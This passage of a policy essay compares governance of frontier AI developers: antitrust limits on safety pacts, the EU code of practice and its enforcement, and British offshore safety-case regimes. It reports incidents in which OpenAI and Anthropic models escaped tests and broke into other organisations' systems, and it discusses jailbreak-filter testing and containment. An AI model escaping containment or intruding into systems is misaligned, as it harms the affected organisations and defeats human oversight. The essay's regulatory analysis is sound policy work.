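Competitors who agree on safety rules also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing on a common test for bioweapons knowledge, or warning one another about a security flaw, carries little risk because each company still decides what to sell and when. An agreement to delay new models for six months is much riskier because customers would get fewer products and the companies would avoid competing. Agreeing not to do business with a developer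 that failed an audit could look like a boycott.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could argue that their agreement was different because it addressed a specific danger and restricted competition no more than necessary, but they could not be sure of winning.

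The president's signature on the accord would not protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer does not stop private parties or states from suing.

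Supervision by an agency with statutory powers offers more protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to brokers' fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. The case also shows the danger of such protection, since customers had paid those fixed rates for generations. If Congress wanted AI developers to agree on when to delay a dangerous model, it could exempt those agreements on the condition that a public agency approved each one, published its terms and set an expiration date.

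## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union has a common standard for frontier developers and a public authority that can fine them, neither of which the White House accord provides. The standard is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts wrote with advice from the companies. Signing is voluntary. Each signatory still writes its own safety framework but must send it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and justify its choices.

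### From the law to the company's promise

The binding duties are in Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

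1. evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce the systemic risks that its development, release or use may create in the EU;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but they do not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 therefore tasks the AI Office, part of the Commission, with organising codes of practice that supply the detail. The code requires each signatory to write a framework for managing its models' risks and a report on each model.

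The Act requires a developer to reduce systemic risks. The code names biological weapons as one of these risks and requires measurable risk tiers. The developer decides in its framework where each tier begins, perhaps where a model gives novices meaningful help in making such weapons. In its report on a model, the developer then argues that the safeguards are good enough for the tier the model has reached.

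### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The idea of a code came late in the negotiations over the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. The final Act kept binding duties but left the detail to a code.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, and the experts published three drafts for comment by companies, civil society groups and academics. The Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a code, as the European Parliament's research service noted (EPRS, 2025). The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives later confirmed that the code was adequate.

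*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers are not on the list either.

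### What a signatory must do

The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The framework must describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The developer must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or its safeguards fail.

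Before release, the developer carries out a full assessment. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already assessed as safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search. If it cannot find them, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or withdraw it.

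The developer normally sends the AI Office its report on the model by the day of release. The report gives detailed reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which officials can use to check what a score means. For example, if a model scored badly on a biology test because it refused to answer, the low score would be weak evidence of what it knows.

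The developer must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. It must do the same for every update and include a list of changes and the reasons for them. At least once a year, the developer must review whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, and record any lapses. For its most capable models, it generally must also update the report every six months.

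### Where the code limits the developer's choices

| Decision | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to assess | Four named risks | Which other risks are systemic |
| Risk tiers | They must be measurable, and one must lie above the model's current level | Where each tier begins |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
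| Security | It must cover insiders and a well-equipped criminal group | Which further attackers to defend against |
| Release | Allowed only if the risk is acceptable | What counts as acceptable, with a justification |

Some of these limits would affect developers' existing practices. OpenAI signed the code, but its Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the code's four specified risks. The code allows other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside those four, so the published framework appears to fall short unless OpenAI has given the AI Office a fuller version.

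Google would also have struggled to treat its February 2026 version of Deep Think as similar to Gemini 3 Pro. A model qualifies as similar only if it scores no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. On one reasoning benchmark, Deep Think's score was more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's.

The code constrains developers least when they decide how much risk to accept. Under its second draft, which Pistillo quotes, companies were to define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final text has no such rule, so companies can still set their thresholds at different levels, as they can under SB 53. Signatories also do not have to put a number on the risk they will accept, because the code allows estimates such as "moderate". The companies' own documents were already weak on this point.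 *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave each of the 12 developers less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

The code also draws on industry custom. It defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time. But for the framework and the model tests it requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test merely by showing that its rivals use it too. Judge Hand took a similar view of the tugs without radios.

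### What signing is worth

A signatory can use its adherence to the code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, for signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. A signatory therefore does not have to prove from scratch that its methods are adequate. However, the Commission can still decide that a company that followed the code failed to meet its legal duties in a particular case.

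A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would protect developers more than the code does. Following the code gives a developer evidence in its favour, but meeting a harmonised standard would give it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities would have to treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless they could show otherwise. For example, if a standard prescribed a particular test for hacking ability and a developer ran it correctly, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption before it could call the testing inadequate.

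Developers that refuse to sign, such as Meta, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. These developers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code therefore influences even companies that reject it. The think tank interface notes that the code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act.

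Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would still have the same duties and, like Meta, would have more to prove. The Commission could also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not define the term, but one reading is that developers could then show compliance only by following the code.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and has been able to since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. If a developer in talks with the Commission offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, and the developer could then no longer change it alone.

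The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, so the kind of stonewalling that California alleges against OpenAI could itself lead to a fine.

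For a developer with a turnover of €12 billion, the maximum is:

0.03 × €12 billion = €360 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the €15 million limit applies. Under the assumptions used earlier for SB 53, a developer of this size would gain about €100 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early. If it had a one in four chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be €90 million, slightly less than the gain. A chance of about 28 per cent would be enough to deter the company, but SB 53's maximum fine is far too small to deter it.

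The actual fine would probably be lower. It must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The same promise in California and the EU

A promise to give outside testers eight weeks with each new model would have different legal effects under SB 53 and the code. SB 53 does not require outside testing, while a signatory to the code must normally use outside evaluators and give them adequate time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, so eight weeks is about double the suggested minimum.

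Suppose the developer amends its framework to allow only one week. Neither California nor the EU requires an official to approve the change in advance. In California, once the amended version applies, the Attorney General can enforce only the one-week promise. In the EU, the AI Office receives the amended framework within five business days and can object that one week is too short, even though the framework allows it.

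If the developer instead leaves the eight-week promise in its framework but stops testing after four weeks, it is in more trouble in California than in the EU, because breaking the promise violates SB 53. In the EU it has departed from the code, which requires signatories to implement their frameworks, but the code is voluntary. To fine the developer for the shortened testing, the Commission would have to show that it breached the AI Act itself, and the developer could answer that four weeks was enough.

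SB 53 also gives the public more information than the code does. It requires developers to publish their frameworks, with limited redactions. Under the code, the AI Office sees the full text, but developers have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials are therefore better placed than California's to notice a weak test, but outside groups such as the Midas Project would have less information if developers published only what the code requires.

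### The first investigations

The Commission's first cases concern the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

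On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a breach.

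The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and that Article 2(8) excludes them from the Act's scope. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Commission therefore had no authority over the escapes, which happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

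Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's "development". But the wording can also mean that a developer must consider those risks once it puts the model on the market, which would leave the exemption intact for models it never releases. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape does not fit the definition well.

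The exemption is weaker for a model that was already on the market. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June, a month before the Hugging Face hack. If that preview placed the model on the EU market, later tests of it might not be exempt. The exemption may also be weaker for unreleased models that staff use in their daily work. Under guidance from the European Commission (2024), a model can count as placed on the market when its developer puts it into service within its own systems. An exception for purely internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk.

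The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by asking what the companies did about their released models after the escapes. The code requires a signatory to reassess its framework if an incident involving one of its models, or a similar model, suggests that the risk may no longer be acceptable. A failure to reassess would concern products on the market, even if the escape itself was exempt research. The failure could also have continued after 2 August, when the Commission's powers began, whereas the companies may argue that they cannot be fined for earlier conduct.

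Incident reporting could lead to another dispute. The code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, whether or not anyone is hurt, whereas SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches, and the Act's definitions apply where they conflict with the code's. A developer could therefore argue that the reporting requirement goes further than the law, which was Meta's objection to the code.

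### Industry influence, slow standards and a small office

Critics say the companies had too much influence on the code. Model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which most other participants did not, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained of privileged access in 2025. Dropping the common scale for risk tiers suited the companies, but that doesn't prove they caused the change. Defenders can point out that independent experts wrote the code, that anyone could read the drafts, and that the final version still requires outside evaluation. The drafters also needed to hear from companies that run model evaluations. A better criticism is that others can't easily answer arguments a company makes in a closed workshop.

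A second objection is that formal standards take too long. The Act treats the code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists, but months after the code appeared the Commission had not requested one. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and ordered the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but that order concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The code was quicker, taking about eleven months, and because it refers to the state of the art, its requirements can rise without a new text. The AI Office has promised to review it at least every two years and can issue guidance in between. That is still slow compared with how often developers revise their own frameworks, and an updated code binds signatories only once they agree to it.

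Staffing is the more serious problem, because the code leaves so much to the AI Office's judgment. An official who receives a developer's justification for its risk tiers has to know enough to reject a bad one. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and for the whole team working on the Act to reach 200. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier developments.

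The drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but they cited estimates suggesting that hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold, let developers show that a model is not among the most advanced, and hire independent experts for its evaluations. It would still need its own staff to judge the experts' work. The drafters recommended copying the UK AI Security Institute, which seeks out specialists, pays them well above normal government rates and hires quickly. The Commission would have to change its recruitment rules to do the same.

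## Safety cases, where the operator must persuade the regulator

A developer that follows the European code sends the AI Office its reasons for releasing a model, often on the day of release, and does not have to wait for a reply. An oil company also writes its own safety document for a platform in British waters, but it may not start operating the platform until the regulator has accepted the document. If the company's argument does not convince the regulator, the platform stays idle, even if nobody can show that it is dangerous.

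### From Piper Alpha to the 1992 regulations

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, and 167 people died. Night-shift workers had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Occidental had a written permit system to prevent that kind of mistake, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that staff routinely ignored it.

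Vielvoye (1990) reported that government inspectors had missed clear deficiencies on the platform and that Cullen criticised the inspectorate's persistent staff shortage. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also oversaw oil production. Energy Voice reported that some people saw this as a conflict of interest.

Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them all. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, took over from the Department of Energy in 1991. New regulations took effect in May 1993 and gave operators of existing installations until November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted.

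Onshore chemical plants already had to send safety reports to officials. Barrell, who ran HSE's new offshore division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that an onshore company only had to provide information, while an offshore company would have to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. He thought it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then neither accept nor reject it. SB 53 is closer to the onshore rules, because a developer describes its approach and no official has to find it convincing.

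### Submission, acceptance and the duty to comply

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* currently require the operator of a production platform to submit its safety case at least six months before it starts work, unless the authorities allow less time. The operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and chosen suitable measures to control them, and that its management system is good enough to keep the platform within the law. An independent verifier examines the safety-critical equipment, and the operator must consider any reservations the verifier raises before it submits the case.

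HSE assesses the case together with the government department responsible for the offshore environment. They can ask for more information or require changes before they accept it. The operator must then review the case at least every five years and whenever the authorities tell it to. It must normally submit a material change three months ahead, and the change has no effect until the authorities accept it. The authorities can also order a revision, giving reasons. If the revision is inadequate, they can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

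The closest parallel to enforcing an AI framework is regulation 28, which requires the operator to follow the procedures in its accepted case that may affect people's safety or the environment. Breaking this rule is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt. A company faces an unlimited fine, and a responsible individual can go to prison for up to two years. There are two defences:

1. Following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety, and there was no time to revise the case.
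2. Someone else caused the breach by failing in their own legal duty to cooperate, and the operator had taken all reasonable precautions to make sure that people followed the procedure.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the first defence. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to run a test to the end, but the model starts attacking another company's network. Staff would be right to shut the model down, yet the developer would seem to have broken its framework.

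Under the offshore rules, an assessor could have asked OpenAI, months before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which models needed the extra safeguards, and OpenAI could not have settled the question in its own favour on the day of release. A developer that wanted to cut its outside testing from eight weeks to four would also have to persuade the regulator first.

The British system is also easier on a company that promises more than the law requires. Under HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, a company may relax a standard it set for itself as long as it still meets the legal minimum. Inspectors may not impose one careful company's practice on everyone else until HSE has recognised it as good practice. This leniency is possible because the legal minimum does not depend on what the company has promised.

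### As low as reasonably practicable

That minimum requires the operator to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The phrase gets its meaning mainly from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A section of underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. According to *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of case summaries from the Barbados Labour Department, the Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much.

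The law required a mine owner to make its roadways secure unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable, as the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains. The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and could leave out the precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The widow won because the Coal Board had not proved such a disproportion.

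Two years earlier, Judge Hand had compared the same quantities in his formula for negligence. The British test differs because the company has the burden of proof and because a cost slightly greater than the benefit is no excuse. If *d* is the disproportion that counts as gross, a company may omit a precaution only when:

*B* > *d* × *P* × *L*

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE considers it unlikely that the company would have to spend more than 10 times that benefit, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

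| Cost of a precaution that eliminates the risk | Required if benefits must exceed costs? | Required if *d* is 10? |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| £50,000 | No | Yes |
| £200,000 | No | No |

The same factor would change the result for the developer weighing a $20 million delay against the risk of an attack on hospitals. At the lowest estimate of that risk, the delay would avoid only $3 million in expected losses, so ordinary negligence law would not require it. Under the British test with a factor of 10, the developer would have to wait unless the delay cost more than $30 million.

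The developer might also have overstated its costs. If an oil company can pump the same oil later, HSE lets it count only the interest on the delayed income and some operating costs, not the value of the oil. An AI developer that releases a model a month late will likewise earn some of the money later, though probably not all of it, because newer models will replace the model sooner than an oil field runs out.

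The factor of 10 is a convention, however. Pipeline companies use it on the recommendation of their trade association, UKOPA, which concedes in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) that there is no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. A smaller factor may be enough where the risk is low. According to UKOPA, draft guidance from the regulator in 2004 cited factors of 2, 3 and 10 from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, the government, regulators and the nuclear industry have since acknowledged that uncertainty about how to apply the test can add cost and delay.

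HSE does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid recognised good practice or to justify an intolerable risk. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, the company should follow whatever existing practice applies and then consider what else it could do. HSE presumes that the company will take those measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate. A frontier developer could not meet this test simply by showing that its rivals had no better safeguards.

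### What a safety case for an AI model looks like

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), AI researchers took up the idea in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included it in their frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute has published outlines of such cases, including one for the claim that a model is incapable of a serious cyberattack.

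That argument no longer works for the most capable models. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, so a case for releasing a model like it has to depend on safeguards. In a hypothetical safety case, the main claim might be that the model, offered only through the company's own service, will not materially raise the chance that criminals shut down a hospital.

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
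|---|---|---|
| The company knows how criminals might use the model | Past attacks and expert advice cover the plausible methods | A study of earlier hospital attacks, reviewed by hospital security staff |
| The filters will stop criminals from getting useful help | Skilled testers could not get past the filters, so criminals won't either (weakest step) | 300 failed attempts by outside testers |
| The company would stop an attack that got past the filters | An attack takes days, while staff can block a user within hours | Timed drills |
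| Nobody can use the model without the safeguards | Outsiders can't steal it, and staff can't switch the filters off alone | Attempted break-ins by a security firm, and access records |

The testers' results are good evidence about the testers' own attempts, but the company needs a conclusion about criminals. Suppose the filters in fact fail once in every 100 independent attempts. The chance that 300 attempts would all fail is then:

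0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05

A 5 per cent chance is small, so the testers' results suggest that the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. But at that rate, a gang that also made 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Criminals can make far more than 300 attempts, share what works and use methods that the testers never tried. The company could strengthen this step with more attempts by better testers. It could also rely less on the filters and more on blocking users quickly, which it can test more directly.

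Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline for supporting the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. The outline presents test results but doesn't explain how they are meant to support the claim. Setting out the argument separately from the evidence makes this weakness visible.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases start too late. Aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. Many AI cases instead treat a finished model as safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. They want the case to begin before training, when a developer can still choose, for example, to limit what the model learns about weapons.

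This is good advice, and a case started before training could explain why the developer expected the model to be safe. But the developer would still need tests to find out whether that expectation was right. Engineers choose an engine's parts and can calculate how each should behave under stress, whereas AI developers do not design a model's abilities one by one and often discover them only by testing the trained model.

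Pistillo proposes connecting safety cases to the frameworks developers already have. A developer would promise in its framework to write a safety case at set points in development and release, and to add safeguards wherever the case gave it too little confidence. The framework would then include a procedure for handling dangers the company hadn't foreseen when it wrote its thresholds. However, the developer would still decide how much confidence was enough unless someone outside the company could reject the case.

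### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers.

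The Nimrod safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. BAE had not resolved about 40 per cent of the hazards it listed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

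This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A safety case encourages it because its writers start with the conclusion that the system is safe and then have to defend it. An AI developer that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe could easily assume that the next one is safe too, although it may be able to do things that the others could not.

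Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would be shorter, easier to understand, and written by companies themselves without relying on consultants. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his principles. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. Changing the name would have achieved little unless someone was assigned to challenge the argument. An AI developer could have a second team write the best case against release and send it to the regulator with the safety case.

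The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also worries that safety cases distort people's judgment, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Cullen similarly called safety cases "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" in a later rail inquiry, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. That describes how companies should use a safety case, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's concern about how they will use one when a profitable release depends on it.

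The Nimrod case is weaker evidence against the offshore system, because the Ministry of Defence operated the aircraft, helped to write the safety case and accepted it. An oil company has to convince an outside regulator. That helps only if the regulator is willing to disagree, and its assessors can also come to believe that a platform with a long safe record must be safe.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

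The best early evidence on the offshore regime is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Companies had submitted 216 cases for existing installations, and HSE had accepted 89 by the end of March 1995. HSE had raised 13 problems that a company had to fix before acceptance and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. One drilling company withdrew its case and took its rig out of the British market after failing to show that the risks to people on board were tolerable.

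In a sample of cases, only about 10 per cent of the objections led to tangible improvements in safety, while the rest led companies to clarify their case or supply more information. Some of those improvements were substantial. One platform operator replaced six mooring lines, and the most expensive change cost about £8 million. HSE argued that companies had fixed other problems in advance because they expected inspectors to look for them. This is plausible, but nobody measured the effect.

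For 13 installations, HSE compared the estimated risks before and after the companies' planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19. The figures came from the companies' own safety cases rather than counts of accidents. Three old platforms accounted for most of the fall. HSE said the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. The industry had also made changes on its own after Piper Alpha, and the government had separately required emergency valves on pipelines.

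Managers generally supported the regime, but many found it bureaucratic. One complained of having to write separate cases for rigs of identical design. Researchers from Aberdeen University, whom HSE hired for the surveys, estimated that the regulations had cost the industry about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Of the offshore workers who returned questionnaires, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the risks were well managed, since the Nimrod that crashed in 2006 had a safety case too.

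British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but this is limited evidence that safety cases work. Even if the old rules had stayed in place and led to one such disaster every 20 years on average, there would have been about a 15 per cent chance of none in the next 38 years. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that support for safety cases rested mostly on opinion rather than measured results.

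Governments have drawn different conclusions from the same record. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes calls for the United States to adopt a system like Britain's after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. American regulators instead required oil companies to have safety management programmes, without making them wait for official acceptance of a safety case. The European Union chose an approach closer to Britain's in a 2013 directive.

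### Could an AI regulator reject a safety case?

With its export controls on Anthropic's models, the United States has already shown that a government can take a frontier model off the market. A safety-case regime would also need officials who could explain why they had rejected an operator's argument.

Britain had to build that capacity for its offshore industry. Barrell reported that his division started with about 100 people in April 1991, had 226 a year later and aimed for about 400 by 1994. The government planned to raise annual funding from £13 million to £35 million over about four years.

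The number of AI safety cases might be manageable. HSE accepted 89 cases in the 16 months after the submission deadline, or about 67 a year. If ten frontier developers each released four major models a year, a regulator would receive 40 cases a year. Hiring would be harder than it was for HSE, which could recruit engineers from other dangerous industries. The people best able to assess frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them or the few institutes that test them.

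Timing is a more serious difficulty. A platform may operate for decades, so six months' notice matters relatively little to its owner. But a frontier model may be out of date in less than a year, so developers would reasonably object to waiting six months for permission, especially if competitors abroad did not have to.

A regulator could shorten the wait by agreeing on the structure of the argument before training, leaving only the test results for the end. Under the offshore rules, operators similarly notify the authorities of a platform's design before they submit the full case. But in HSE's early experience, companies that submitted detailed designs tended to do so too late for its comments to make much difference, while early submissions inevitably lacked detail.

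The strongest objection is that AI regulators would lack criteria for accepting a safety case. HSE's assessors could compare a platform with engineering standards and agreed limits on the risk of death. Barrell also rejected letting companies negotiate everything case by case, and Cullen had wanted some minimum standards. AI has no agreed limit on the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and no settled way to measure that chance. Without such criteria, an official might approve whatever a well-resourced company submitted, or reject a useful model out of caution.

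Supporters can answer that putting the burden of proof on the operator makes the regulator's job easier. The regulator only has to find a step in the argument that the evidence doesn't support, rather than measure the risk. METR's reviewers did something like this when they faulted Anthropic's argument about misalignment while agreeing with its conclusion. A regulator with HSE's powers could have sent Anthropic's report back for that reason alone.

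HSE's criteria were also incomplete when it started. In 1995 it still reported a lack of meaningful standards for detecting fires and gas leaks, and doubted some of the models that companies used to calculate risk. It improved the standards while it assessed cases. But its assessors already understood how fires spread and how steel fails better than anyone yet understands how an AI model comes to deceive its overseers.

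On present evidence, no AI regulator could responsibly judge a safety case covering every danger a frontier model might pose. The EU's AI Office has too few specialists to use its legal powers for this, and the UK AI Security Institute, which does have specialists, depends on developers' consent.

A regulator could start with narrower claims, such as that a model under test cannot reach the internet or that outsiders cannot steal its weights. Security engineers already have ways to check these claims, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what can happen when containment fails. An official could reject the safety case for a test because of an open network connection, without deciding how likely the model was to misuse it.
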